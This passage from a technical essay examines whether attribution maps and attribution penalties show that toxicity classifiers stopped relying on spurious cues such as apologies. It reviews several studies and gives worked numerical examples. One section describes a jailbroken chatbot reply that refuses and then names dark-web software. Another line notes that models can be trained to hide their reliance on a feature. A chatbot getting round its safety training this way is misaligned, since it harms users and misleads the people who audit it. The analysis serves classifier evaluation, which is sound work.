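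Two more groups of 80 saw the prediction with highlights on either the most toxic passage alone or single words chosen by a much simpler model. Neither group's results differed significantly from those of people who saw the full highlights. Shaded maps might work better, and professional moderators might use highlights differently. Participants were judging comments, not looking for spurious cues in a classifier, so the experiment doesn't show how well highlights help people find those cues.

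*Beyond Accuracy* is more optimistic about moderation but has less evidence. Dhara and Sheth trained RoBERTa on 20,000 news comments and compared Shapley values with integrated gradients on selected examples. The classifier was right on 94% of the test comments but missed 120 of the 316 toxic ones. Always answering "non-toxic" would have been right on 92%. Shapley values tended to highlight a few explicit words, including in a sarcastic political comment that the classifier wrongly flagged. Integrated gradients spread the scores over more words, which Dhara and Sheth take as greater sensitivity to context. The spread could also be noise, since Bastings and colleagues found that, on BERT, integrated gradients often failed to rank a planted cue first.

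Dhara and Sheth suggest that such explanations can support human moderators, but no moderators took part in their study. The two researchers interpreted the maps themselves, knowing which predictions were wrong.

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) did improve people's judgements with a different kind of help in *ComplLLM*. They asked 232 people whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic and always showed them an earlier rating by one group of annotators. With only that rating, participants were right 49.8% of the time. When an AI model's verdict was added, they were right 48.2% of the time, even though the verdicts were informative. Accuracy rose to 60.9% when a language model instead briefly described evidence that the earlier rating probably didn't reflect. Guo and colleagues had trained the language model to find evidence in the conversation, not to explain a classifier. Its descriptions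 could help a moderator notice the instructions after an apology, but they would not show a developer whether the classifier had relied on the apology.

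## Training a classifier to lower the scores of spurious words

Developers can use attribution scores during training as well as afterwards. They list the words that should not matter and penalise the classifier when any of them gets a score far from zero.

### The attribution penalty

Ordinary training minimises a classification loss, which grows as the probability of the correct label falls. An attribution penalty adds a second term:

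total loss = classification loss + λ × Σ φ(w)²

The sum runs over the listed words that occur in the text, φ(w) is the attribution score of word *w*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the scores are squared, positive and negative scores of equal size add the same penalty, and one score of 2 adds as much as four scores of 1. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) describes an early version that penalised plain gradients.

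A simplified example shows what λ trades off. Suppose ordinary training would give "I'm sorry" a score of −4, and moving the score to some other value φ raises the classification loss by (φ + 4)². Training then minimises

(φ + 4)² + λφ²

which is smallest at φ = −4/(1 + λ). The score is −3.6 for λ = 0.1, −2 for λ = 1 and −0.4 for λ = 9, and it never quite reaches zero. Meanwhile the classification loss rises by 0.1, 4 and 13. It rises even though the phrase is spurious, because the phrase helps to predict the labels in the training data.

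The effect of λ depends on the unit of the scores. If the scores are measured in probability, a score of 0.001 adds only a millionth to the sum, so λ must be about a million for such a score to matter. If they are measured in logits, λ = 1 can already have a strong effect.

Developers usually try several strengths and keep the one that does best on held-out texts. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026), which describes a related method that pushes scores towards the words people marked as reasons, compares nine strengths from 0.001 to 10 by their F1. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are toxic) with recall (the share of toxic texts that get flagged):

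F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the held-out texts come from the same source as the training texts, they contain the same spurious correlations. Choosing λ by F1 can then result in a penalty too weak to stop the classifier from relying on those correlations.

### Integrated gradients with a target of zero

Liu and Avci (2019), working at Google, applied the idea to toxicity classification in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*. They used integrated gradients and a slightly more general penalty, (φ(w) − t)², where *t* is a target that the developer chooses. They set *t* to 0 for identity terms. They trained a small convolutional network, which processes text in runs of two to four words, on 95,692 Wikipedia comments, 9.7% of them toxic.

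In the ordinary classifier, "gay" had an average score of 0.272 in probability. The sentence "I am gay" got a toxicity probability of 0.915, while "I am straight" got 0.085. After training with the penalty, the average score of "gay" was 0.000, and the two sentences got 0.141 and 0.144, respectively.

To measure bias, Liu and Avci filled templates such as "Being ___ is wonderful" and "You are a moronic ___" with different identity terms. They computed the share of harmless sentences that the classifier flagged, overall and for each term, and added up the differences:

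false-positive gap = Σ over terms |overall rate − rate for the term|

The false-negative gap does the same for toxic sentences that the classifier missed. A classifier that flags nothing would have no gaps, so the table also gives a ranking score, which is the chance that the classifier assigns a higher toxicity probability to a random toxic template sentence than to a random harmless one.

| Training | F1, all comments | F1, comments with identity terms | Ranking score, templates | False-positive gap | False-negative gap |
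|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.728 | 0.692 | 0.885 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| Identity terms replaced by a placeholder | 0.607 | 0.528 | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attribution penalty | 0.752 | 0.697 | 0.952 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary, then two rounds with the penalty | 0.720 | 0.660 | 0.925 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

The placeholder removes the gaps by construction, but F1 falls sharply. The penalty nearly closes the gaps without that loss. On real comments with identity terms, F1 barely changes, so an ordinary test would have revealed almost nothing about the correction. Liu and Avci relied on the templates because the original test comments have the same bias as the training comments.

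Training with the penalty also changed the word vectors. In the ordinary classifier, the nearest neighbours of "gay" were swear words. In the classifier trained with the penalty, the nearest was the padding token, followed by words such as "tweaking" and "ridiculous". This change is more informative than the fall in the scores, because Liu and Avci set up the training so that the penalty did not adjust the word vectors directly.

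The penalty can also raise the scores of known toxic words, by setting their target to 1. With only 5% of the training data, the average score of "moron" was 0.002 after ordinary training and 0.462 with the penalty. The penalty raised accuracy considerably when data were scarce, but the benefit shrank as the training data came to include enough examples for the ordinary classifier to learn the words without it.

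Liu and Avci name three weaknesses of the method. The classifier learns to disregard an identity term even when someone uses it as an insult, people have to write the list of terms by hand, and the templates may reflect the biases of whoever wrote them. Training was also slow because it had to differentiate integrated gradients, which are themselves computed from gradients. A run that normally took one minute took thirty, though using 10 steps along the path instead of 50 cut this to six minutes.

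### Hate speech on Gab and Stormfront

Kennedy and colleagues applied the penalty to BERT a year later. Their main data were 24,353 training posts from Gab, 2,027 of them hateful, and 1,586 test posts. They also used sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They picked 25 group identifiers, including "muslim", "gay", "white", "religion" and the misspelling "democat", from the words that a linear classifier weighted most heavily on Gab. Ten of the identifiers were also prominent on Stormfront.

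Kennedy and colleagues computed the penalised scores with Sampling and Occlusion, which averages a phrase's deletion score over varied surrounding words. They reasoned that penalising this average would reduce the effect of "muslim" by itself while still letting the classifier use it in combination with other words. They also tried penalising plain deletion scores. They compared these methods with a simpler one, word removal, which deletes the listed words from both training and test texts.

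To test for false alarms, they collected 12,500 New York Times articles containing the 25 identifiers in equal proportions, and 5,000 containing the ten Stormfront identifiers. They assumed that the articles contained no hate speech except in quotations, so accuracy on them is the share that the classifier does not flag. All figures in the table are percentages, averaged over ten training runs.

| Training | Gab: precision | Gab: recall | Gab: F1 | Gab: news accuracy | Stormfront: F1 | Stormfront: news accuracy |
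|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 69.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 77.8 | 55.4 | 92.3 |
| Word removal | 67.6 | 60.1 | 63.4 | 89.8 | 54.6 | 92.5 |
| Penalty on deletion scores, λ = 0.1 | 60.6 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 89.4 | 53.8 | 95.4 |
| Penalty on Sampling and Occlusion, λ = 0.1 | 70.2 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 55.6 | 93.9 |
| Penalty on Sampling and Occlusion, λ = 1 | 64.3 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 90.1 | 55.0 | 95.4 |

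On Gab, the stronger penalty cut the number of flagged news articles from about 2,780 to 1,240. F1 fell by 1.2 points, which is within the variation between training runs. Removing the words did as well on the news articles but missed about 149 of the 372 hateful test posts, compared with 114 for the stronger penalty. Khani and Liang saw a similar loss when they replaced identity terms with a placeholder.

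The weaker penalty kept F1 highest but removed less than half as many false alarms as the stronger one, a trade-off controlled by λ. The benefit of the sampling step is less clear. Penalising plain deletion scores gave the same high recall, and its lower precision on Gab left F1 only 2.5 points below that of the stronger Sampling and Occlusion penalty. Training with the two kinds of penalty took about two and a half and four times as long as ordinary training, much less than with Liu and Avci's penalty.

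Kennedy and colleagues also ranked words by their average scores before and after this training. "Muslim" fell by 1,855 places, "homosexuality" by 1,368, "islam" by 882 and "jews" by 773, while the top-ranked word, a slur, stayed first. "Traitor", "blamed", "poisoned" and "infection" moved into the top 20, with "infection" rising 2,556 places. They take this as a sign that the classifier had learned from the words around the identity terms.

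Some of the changes fit that account less well. "Stayed" rose 5,606 places into the same top 20, and "ought" rose 229, though neither word has much to do with hate. The penalised classifier may have picked up new chance cues, as Khani and Liang's work on removing features would predict. "Mexican" was on the list but fell only 51 places. Ranks also exaggerate small changes in score, because if thousands of words score near zero, a tiny change can move one of them many places.

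### The reproduction and later tests

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiments with the original code on a slower graphics processor. They ran only the weaker Sampling and Occlusion penalty on Gab and only the stronger one on Stormfront, so they did not retest the rise from 77.8% to 90.1%.

| Training | Gab: F1 | Gab: news accuracy | Stormfront: F1 | Stormfront: news accuracy |
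|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 60.1 | 70.5 | 56.5 | 91.9 |
| Word removal | 57.8 | 84.4 | 55.9 | 93.5 |
| Penalty on deletion scores, λ = 0.1 | 56.5 | 90.2 | 55.2 | 92.6 |
| Penalty on Sampling and Occlusion, λ = 0.1 | 64.2 | 74.6 | not run | not run |
| Penalty on Sampling and Occlusion, λ = 1 | not run | not run | 56.9 | 90.9 |

Purohit and colleagues conclude that they reproduced the Stormfront results but not the higher recall on Gab. Their numbers seem to support nearly the opposite conclusion. On Stormfront, news accuracy fell by one point with the Sampling and Occlusion penalty, whereas it rose by three in the original experiment. On Gab, every recall figure was lower than in the original, but the penalised classifier's recall was still 10 points higher than that of word removal, compared with 9 in the original. News accuracy on Gab also rose, by 4 points with the Sampling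 and Occlusion penalty and by 20 with the penalty on deletion scores. The researchers had little time for repeated runs, so the small differences on Stormfront are weak evidence either way.

Tests on other data gave mixed results. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, tried the Sampling and Occlusion penalty on English tweets about women, some of them misogynistic. They measured bias with template sentences and a ranking score like Liu and Avci's, computed separately for each identity term and averaged. The penalty improved this score from 71.0 to 78.1, where random guessing scores 50, but F1 on real misogynistic tweets fell from 70.2 to 60.5. On a second collection of hateful tweets, the ranking score fell from 69.4 to 56.2. F1 rose, but 88% of those tweets were hateful, so a classifier that flagged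 every tweet would have an even higher F1.

The results also depended heavily on the list. When Attanasio and colleagues removed "woman" and "women" from it, the ranking score on the first collection fell to 68.6, below ordinary BERT's, and F1 fell to 43.7. A developer who leaves a group off the list may therefore make the classifier worse.

Several researchers have tried to generate the list automatically. *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection* (Bose, Aletras and colleagues, 2022) updates it after every pass through the training data. The method adds words that score highly when the classifier mislabels examples in a small labelled sample from another source, but not when it labels them correctly. Averaged over six pairs of training and test collections, ordinary BERT had an F1 of 57.3, two versions of Kennedy and colleagues' method had 54.3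 and 56.0, and the updated lists had 58.4 to 58.9, depending on the attribution method. The gains are small, but they were measured on data that the classifier was not trained on.

In *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026) penalise the quarter of tokens with the largest scores in each text, instead of using a list. For classifiers trained on reviews and tested on tweets, the gap in F1 was 0.244, compared with 0.261 when the tokens were chosen at random. The method would be risky for toxicity, because the highest-scoring word in a toxic comment is often the insult.

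### When the score was the target

Liu and Avci trained their classifier to give "gay" an attribution score of zero, and the score fell from 0.272 to 0.000. When an attribution score has been a training target, a low score shows that training met the target, but not whether the classifier stopped using the word. The same applies to the ranks of the listed words in Kennedy and colleagues' experiment. "Mosques" was not on their list and fell by 260 places, which is slightly better evidence, although its score still came from the method used in training.

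Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained classifiers of film reviews to give high scores to the words that people had marked as reasons for the label. When they used the last layer's attention weights as the scores, agreement with the marked words rose from 35.6 to 78.6 out of 100. They then scored the same classifier with five methods that had not been used in training. Agreement changed by 0.3 points or less for four of these methods and rose from 59.0 to 64.5 for the fifth. Anyone who checked only the attention weights would have concluded that the classifier had learned to rely on the marked words.

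Ferreira and colleagues also changed the other scores by using attention rollout and forcing its mismatch with the marked words close to the minimum. Agreement for DecompX rose from 57.5 to 81.3. But F1 fell by about 3 points on the original test reviews and by roughly 1.5 to 2.5 on reviews from other sources, so relying more on sensible words did not make the classifier more accurate.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) found a similar gap between scores and behaviour with images. It used photographs with items of clothing pasted onto them and planted cues, such as a coloured square, that usually matched the type of clothing. Attribution penalties increased the share of importance on the clothing by up to 14 points on average, but improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average when the cue no longer matched the clothing. Training on extra copies of the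 images that showed only the clothing improved that accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

All of this can happen without bad intent, but developers can also deliberately train a model to show low scores for a feature it still uses, as Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022) point out in *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*.

In Kennedy and colleagues' study, the independent evidence comes from the news-article test, because it measures how the classifier treats texts that played no part in the penalty. Such tests were uncommon at the time. *ER-Test* (2022) reports that most earlier work on these penalties used test data from the same source as the training data, and that the few tests on other data were small.

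The Gab results suggest that the penalty did not make the classifier flag less text overall. The classifier with the stronger penalty flagged about 400 of the 1,586 Gab test posts, compared with about 356 for ordinary BERT (both calculated from precision and recall), but it flagged less than half as many news articles. Because every article contained a listed identity term, the news test cannot separate a weaker response to those terms from a weaker response to news writing. It also cannot show that the classifier no longer depends on the terms, since it still flagged one harmless article in ten.

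## Does a highlighted example show that a spurious feature was removed?

An attribution penalty trains the classifier to lower the same attribution scores that developers might later cite as evidence that a spurious feature was removed. Other training methods don't use these scores, so a low score for "I'm sorry" after training looks like independent evidence that the classifier no longer relies on the phrase. How strong that evidence is depends first on what "removed" means.

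### Three meanings of "removed"

Developers can delete a feature from the input, as Kennedy and colleagues did when they removed identity terms from every text. Anyone can verify the deletion by searching the texts that reach the classifier, but this check covers only the listed words. For example, a reply stripped of "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" may still open with "Unfortunately", and the classifier can use that word instead.

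Developers can also try to erase a feature from the classifier's internal representation, so that the vector *h* carries no information about whether a reply apologised. The output layer then could not use the apology. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier that predicts from *h* whether the text has the feature. If the probe does no better than guessing, researchers conclude that the feature is gone.

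Finally, a feature may have no effect on the output:

z(text with the feature) = z(text without it), for every text

Classifier B meets this condition for both apologies. Testing the condition requires changing the texts and running the classifier again. A single text on which the logit changes refutes the claim, while a large and varied set of texts on which it doesn't change makes the claim credible but doesn't prove it. This is the sense of "removed" that matters to someone whose comment or chatbot reply the classifier judges, because merely encoding an apology doesn't harm them.

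Erasing a feature from the representation would guarantee that it has no effect, but probes are a poor way to show that it has been erased. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can rely on features other than the one it is supposed to detect, even when that feature alone would give perfect accuracy.

A small invented example shows why. Suppose *h* has just two numbers, *a* for how apologetic a reply is and *m* for how harmless its content is. The data contain four replies:

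| Reply | *a* | *m* | *a* + *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| apologises, harmless | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| apologises at length, harmful | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| no apology, harmful | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| blunt, no apology, harmless | −3 | 1 | −2 |

The sign of *a* identifies the apologetic replies perfectly, but two of the four replies are only 1 away from the boundary. The sign of *a* + *m* also identifies them perfectly, with every reply √2 (about 1.41) from the boundary. Training tends to produce the wider gap, so the probe also uses *m*, even though whether a reply is apologetic doesn't depend on its harmlessness.

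This makes a probe's accuracy weak evidence either that a feature remains or that it has been removed. Suppose that knowing whether a reply is harmless is enough to guess correctly 80% of the time whether it apologises. A probe can then reach 80% accuracy even after every trace of the apology itself has gone, because a toxicity classifier has to encode harmlessness. But 80% accuracy doesn't show that the apology has gone either. Kumar and colleagues trained RoBERTa to recognise contradictory sentence pairs while making it hard for a probe to detect negation words, a known spurious cue in those data. The probe's accuracy fell only to about the level expected from the correlation, and the classifier still depended on the negation words.

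Erasing what a probe finds can harm a classifier. One method removes the direction that the probe uses from the vectors, trains a new probe and repeats. Kumar and colleagues applied it to classifiers that they had trained not to use the cue, so it should have changed nothing. In a synthetic task, accuracy eventually fell to chance level, 50%. In one run, when accuracy first began to drop, changing the cue moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had in the original classifier. Their proofs assume a simple linear set-up, but the failures also appeared in RoBERTa classifiers that don't meet those assumptions. Kumar and colleagues suggest focusing on a classifier's predictions instead of its representation.

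### The apologies in the dark-web reply

Cheng and colleagues make a claim about the effect on the output. Their training method aims to stop a classifier of chatbot replies from relying on spurious features, and it uses no attribution scores. The six labels on each training reply, from people and language models, often conflict. Training repeats these steps:

1. A small RoBERTa network reads a reply and gives each of its six labels a weight. The weighted labels add up to a soft label, such as 0.8 toxic and 0.2 non-toxic.
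2. The main classifier, a larger RoBERTa network, takes a trial step of training on the soft labels.
3. The method measures the resulting loss on 1,000 replies with verified labels, separately for each group of replies, and picks out the group with the highest loss.
4. It adjusts the small network to lower that loss, then trains the main classifier on the improved soft labels.

Each group pairs one of 15 topics with one of the two correct labels. An algorithm found the topics by looking for words that occur together. The table gives the accuracy on 2,000 test replies, averaged over three training runs. "Average" is the mean accuracy over the groups, and "worst group" is the lowest accuracy in any group.

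| Training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the six labels | 79.2% | 59.6% |
| Majority vote, worst-group objective | 79.8% | 62.3% |
| Plain soft labels (share of the votes) | 85.5% | 62.6% |
| The 1,000 verified replies alone, worst-group objective | 85.0% | 67.1% |
| Learned soft labels, objective that ignores the groups | 86.7% | 68.3% |
| Learned soft labels, worst-group objective | 89.8% | 77.8% |

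The improvement over plain soft labels is large, 15 points in the worst group. Cheng and colleagues add an explanation method to show what the classifier bases its predictions on. The method cuts a reply into blocks and ranks them by deletion score.

They illustrate the method with a longer version of the dark-web reply, in which the chatbot answers twice. Under the tag "CLASSIC", it says that it is sorry, cannot provide the website, has limited knowledge and is unable to go there. Under the tag "JAILBREAK", the usual word for getting a chatbot around its safety training, it names the software to use. The example highlights important blocks in red and less significant ones in green. Cheng and colleagues report that the prediction relies mainly on the sentence about the software and disregards "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". They conclude that their training can reduce the influence of such phrases.

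The illustration also gives the six labels and their learned weights, but no attribution scores, and there is no matching map for a comparison classifier. The conclusion therefore rests on five premises:

1. "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" are spurious cues in these data.
2. A block's deletion score measures its influence on the classifier.
3. What holds for this reply holds for other replies.
4. A comparison classifier did rely on the phrases.
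5. The new training caused the difference.

### Are the phrases cues in these data?

Cheng and colleagues report that 82% of the non-toxic replies contain "I cannot" and 81% contain "I'm sorry", and they take this as the reason a classifier would associate the phrases with harmlessness. But the correlation also depends on how often the phrases appear in toxic replies. If 20% of toxic replies contained "I'm sorry", its presence would multiply the odds of "non-toxic" by 0.81/0.20, or about 4. If 81% did, the phrase would carry no information about the label, and if 90% did, its presence would slightly lower the odds of "non-toxic".

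In most collections it would be safe to assume that toxic replies apologise less often, but this one needs checking because of the double answers. A chatbot that first refuses and then complies produces a toxic reply with a full apology in it. If many of the toxic replies have this format, the difference in how often toxic and non-toxic replies apologise could be small.

The premise is still probably true, because a chatbot that complies has no reason to apologise. Ravuru and Srivastava also found a very strong association between apologetic refusals and one label in another collection of chatbot replies. Cheng and colleagues have released the data, so the missing percentage would be easy to compute.

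### Identical maps of A and B

Deletion scores miss cues that duplicate each other, even though they seem the safest kind of evidence because they come from running the classifier itself. The table shows the maps this method would produce for classifiers A and B on two replies, one severe and one milder, that each contain both apologies.

| Reply | Classifier | Instructions | "I'm sorry" | "I cannot" | Logit | Verdict |
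|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| severe (d = 1) | A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | toxic |
| severe (d = 1) | B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | toxic |
| milder (d = 0.5) | A | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | non-toxic |
| milder (d = 0.5) | B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | toxic |

For each reply, the two maps are the same. A passes the milder reply only because of the apologies, but its map gives them no score. A developer who read the map would conclude that the apologies had no effect on A and that the reply passed because its instructions were too mild to flag.

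This is common in the data. If 82% of the non-toxic replies contain one phrase and 81% contain the other, at least 63% contain both (82 + 81 − 100). A classifier trained on these replies could learn to treat either phrase alone as enough to label a reply non-toxic. The dark-web reply also has other similar cues, such as the remark about limited knowledge, so a classifier could still recognise it as a refusal even if both phrases were deleted.

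The best defense of Cheng and colleagues is that they may not have scored the phrases separately. In the dark-web reply, the two phrases are next to each other in one sentence. If a single block covered the whole sentence, deleting it would remove all of these cues together. The score would then be −4 for A and 0 for B, so the method could tell the two apart.

The colours might not, however. They show relative importance, and an effect of −4 is smaller in magnitude than the instructions' effect of 6. A map that colours the most important block red and the others green would look the same for A and B even with the larger block. Printing the scores would have solved this and also shown their signs, which matter because retraining can reverse a word's effect, as it did in Debiased-BERT.

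### What Shapley values and integrated gradients can guarantee

A better attribution method may not make the inference reliable either. On the severe reply with both apologies, Shapley values and integrated gradients give each phrase −2 in A and 0 in B. Both methods are complete (their scores add up to the change in the logit) and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no method with these two properties can guarantee a correct answer to this sort of question.

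Their theorem concerns one text and one feature whose value can move a little way up or down. Someone wants to know which of two descriptions fits the classifier within that small range, for example "the logit stays flat" or "the logit rises". They apply some rule that takes only the attribution score and returns one of the two answers. Let the specificity be the probability of a correct answer that the rule can guarantee for every flat classifier, and the sensitivity the same for every rising one. Then, for any rule,

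specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin and ignoring the score gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule can guarantee more than guessing does.

The theorem assumes that the feature can take a continuous range of values and that the reference input, or at least some of the reference inputs if there are several, lies outside the small range of interest. It also assumes that the possible classifiers include functions made of straight pieces that behave in either way inside that range and bend outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

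The core of the proof is the case where the logit depends on a single feature. Completeness then fixes the score at f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the reference value, so the score depends on the function's values at two points and not on its slope at either. Take x = 1 and x′ = 0. A function that equals 3 everywhere scores 0, and so does one that equals 3 at both points but climbs steeply through x = 1. A function that is flat around x = 1 can have any score, depending on its value at 0. Linearity extends the argument to classifiers with many features, because one can add up such functions, one for each feature.

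So a score of zero does not imply that the output is insensitive to a feature, and a non-zero score does not imply that the output is sensitive to it near the text in question. But a non-zero score does prove that the feature affects the output for some input if the method gives zero to every feature that never affects the output, as *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) requires. A non-zero integrated-gradients score for "I'm sorry" would therefore refute the claim that a classifier never uses the phrase, though a score of zero cannot confirm it.

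The theorem is a worst-case result, so it shows that misleading classifiers exist but not that ordinary training produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this limitation with an average-case result. For a family of simple curves with a random coefficient, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the direction of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets and tried to identify the features to which the output was unusually sensitive. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did better on some of the tabular data sets but not on images. None of the data sets contained text, so the results are a reason for caution about explanations of toxicity classifiers, but they do not measure how well these methods work on them.

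There is also a gap between the theorem and the question about apologies. A phrase is either in a reply or not, so it has no small range in which to vary. If it acts separately from everything else, a complete and linear score equals the logit with the phrase minus the logit without it, which is exactly what the developer wants to know. (The vectors that represent the phrase inside the network do vary continuously, so the theorem applies to them.) For whole phrases, the trouble comes from interactions. Consider a classifier with the logit

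4(s + c − 2sc)

The logit is 4 for a reply with exactly one of the phrases "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and 0 for a reply with both or neither. A classifier might learn something like this if real refusals nearly always used both phrases and a lone apology tended to precede harmful instructions. In a reply with both, s = c = 1. Adding "I'm sorry" changes the logit by +4 if it comes first and by −4 if it comes after "I cannot", so its Shapley value is the average, 0. Integrated gradients follow the path s = c = α, along which the gradient for "I'm sorry" is 4(1 − 2α). This gradient falls from 4 to −4 as α goes from 0 to 1, so it also averages 0. Yet deleting either phrase raises the logit from 0 to 4, and the classifier then flags the reply.

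The next table compares the scores of "I'm sorry" in a reply with both phrases.

| Method | A | B | 4(s + c − 2sc) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "I'm sorry" alone | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Delete both phrases together | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Shapley value or integrated gradients | −2 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, B, the only classifier that ignores the apologies, is indistinguishable from one of the other two. The theorem does not apply to the method Cheng and colleagues used, because deletion scores are not complete, but that method fails on A for a different reason. Using two methods would help here. Deleting each phrase alone and then both together distinguishes all three classifiers but takes more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend running the classifier on many altered inputs to find out whether it uses a feature.

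### From one reply to all replies

Cheng and colleagues present the dark-web reply as an example, and they may well have looked at many others. But their conclusion is about the classifier in general, and an apology can affect a classifier's output for some replies and not others. In A, for instance, "I'm sorry" makes a difference only when "I cannot" is absent. Someone also chose which example to publish, so it may not be typical.

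Even scores averaged over a whole data set can miss a feature that a model depends on. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a function that depends on a feature whose Shapley value is zero at every point in the data. The Shapley calculation mixes feature values from different data points, so it also runs the function on combinations that never occur. The function's values on those combinations can cancel out the feature's effect on the combinations that do occur. They built this example deliberately and don't show that ordinary training produces such a function.

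Their solution is to shuffle the values of each feature separately across the data set before computing the scores, so that every feature varies independently of the others. They prove that if a feature's Shapley value is zero on all the combinations this can produce, the function doesn't depend on the feature. They also prove a version for small values, and it holds for KernelSHAP as well.

The classifier with the logit 4(s + c − 2sc) shows what shuffling adds. Suppose every reply in the data has both phrases or neither. "I'm sorry" then has a Shapley value of 0 in every reply, so examining more maps would not reveal that the classifier uses it. Shuffling produces some replies with "I'm sorry" alone, where its value is 4. For real text, shuffling means adding and removing apologies regardless of what else a reply contains. The resulting replies may read oddly, so the classifier's unfamiliarity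 with such text becomes a problem again.

### Was there any reliance to remove?

If an ordinary classifier had also coloured the apologies green, the green in the new classifier's map would not be a result of the new training. A correlation in the data doesn't show whether an ordinary classifier would do this, since two networks trained on the same data can use different cues. Cheng and colleagues report that a model wrongly passed a similar reply because of the phrase "I must remind you that", but that is a different phrase, and a wrong verdict alone doesn't identify its cause. The six annotators of the dark-web reply split three against three, so plain soft labels give it a target of 0.5. A classifier trained on such targets could misjudge similar replies without using the apology.

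Theory supports Cheng and colleagues on this point. Besides their result on probes, Kumar and colleagues prove a similar one for the main classifier. If a spurious feature correlates with the label in the examples closest to the decision boundary, training will make the classifier use it even when the core features alone would give perfect accuracy. So an ordinary classifier can reasonably be expected to have relied on the apologies to some extent. But to claim that this reliance fell, one needs to know how large it was.

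A map of the comparison classifier would help, but one map from each classifier is not enough. Suppose two training runs on the same data, differing only in their random starting point, produce the logits 6d − 4s and 6d − 4c. The two classifiers agree on replies that contain both phrases or neither. In one map, "I'm sorry" scores −4 and "I cannot" scores 0, while in the other the scores are reversed. Someone who compared the scores of "I'm sorry" would see its influence disappear, although both classifiers pass the same apologetic replies.

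*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that this problem is general. When features are correlated, no ranking can simultaneously be faithful to each model, stay stable across equally good models, and order every pair of features. The paper's remedy is to average the scores over several trained models, which makes them more stable but leaves the features within a correlated group unordered. This matters little for the apologies, because a developer mainly wants to know the influence of the whole group. Cheng and colleagues trained each classifier three times to measure accuracy, so they could have averaged the maps too.

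### What the accuracy figures add

Accuracy measures what the classifier does, so it avoids the difficulties of interpreting a map. The 15-point gain in worst-group accuracy is too large to attribute to chance, since the standard deviation over the three runs was 4.4 points for plain soft labels and 0.6 for the new method. The new training very probably caused the gain, but it is uncertain whether less reliance on apologies contributed.

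Better labels could explain much of the gain. On chatbot replies, human labels were generally better than language models' labels, and the new method can give the worse labels less weight. Adding the worst-group objective to majority-vote labels raised worst-group accuracy by less than three points, which suggests that the labels were limiting the classifier's accuracy. Better labels might also reduce the classifier's reliance on apologies, if the method gives less weight to the annotators whom apologies mislead. But even if every reply were labelled correctly, the harmless ones would contain apologies just as often.

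The groups don't isolate the apologies either, because each one is defined by a topic and a label. A group of 100 toxic replies might include 20 that apologise. If one classifier gets 63 of the other 80 right, a second gets 78 right, and both miss all 20 apologies, accuracy rises from 63% to 78%. That is almost exactly the reported gain, even though the second classifier does no better on the apologies.

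"Sorry" is among the top words of one of the 15 topics, so the toxic replies on that topic probably contain many apologies. The new classifier got 77.8% right in its worst group, so it did at least that well on this one, assuming the test set contained such replies. It clearly doesn't pass every reply that apologises. This is better evidence than the coloured example, but it doesn't show that the feature was removed, for two reasons. First, the 62.6% for plain soft labels is also a worst-group figure, so the comparison classifier may already have done well on this group. Second, classifier A, which relies heavily on apologies, still flags every apologetic reply in which *d* is above two thirds, so it would also get 78% of the group's toxic replies right if 78% of them were that severe.

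## Testing for dependence by changing the text

Neither the coloured dark-web reply nor the accuracy figures could establish whether the new classifier still depends on apologies. A more direct test is to add "I'm sorry" to some replies, delete it from others, and run the classifier on both versions of each. A deletion score already makes this comparison for one phrase in one reply. A full test runs both the corrected classifier and the comparison classifier on many texts, edited in several ways.

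### Insertions, deletions and swaps on A and B

Suppose A is the comparison classifier and B is the corrected one. The test replies are all harmful, half of them severe (d = 1) and half milder (d = 0.5).

| Edit | Change in A's logit | A's verdicts that change | Change in B's logit | B's verdicts that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert "I'm sorry" into a reply with neither phrase | −4 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
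| Delete "I'm sorry" from a reply with both phrases | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Delete both phrases from a reply with both | +4 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Replace "I'm sorry" with "I cannot" in a reply with only "I'm sorry" | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Deleting both phrases from a severe reply raises A's logit from 2 to 6 and leaves B's at 6. A flags the reply either way, so a developer who looked only at verdicts would miss the dependence. On a milder reply, the same edit raises A's logit from −1 to 3, which shows that A had wrongly passed harmful instructions because they came with an apology.

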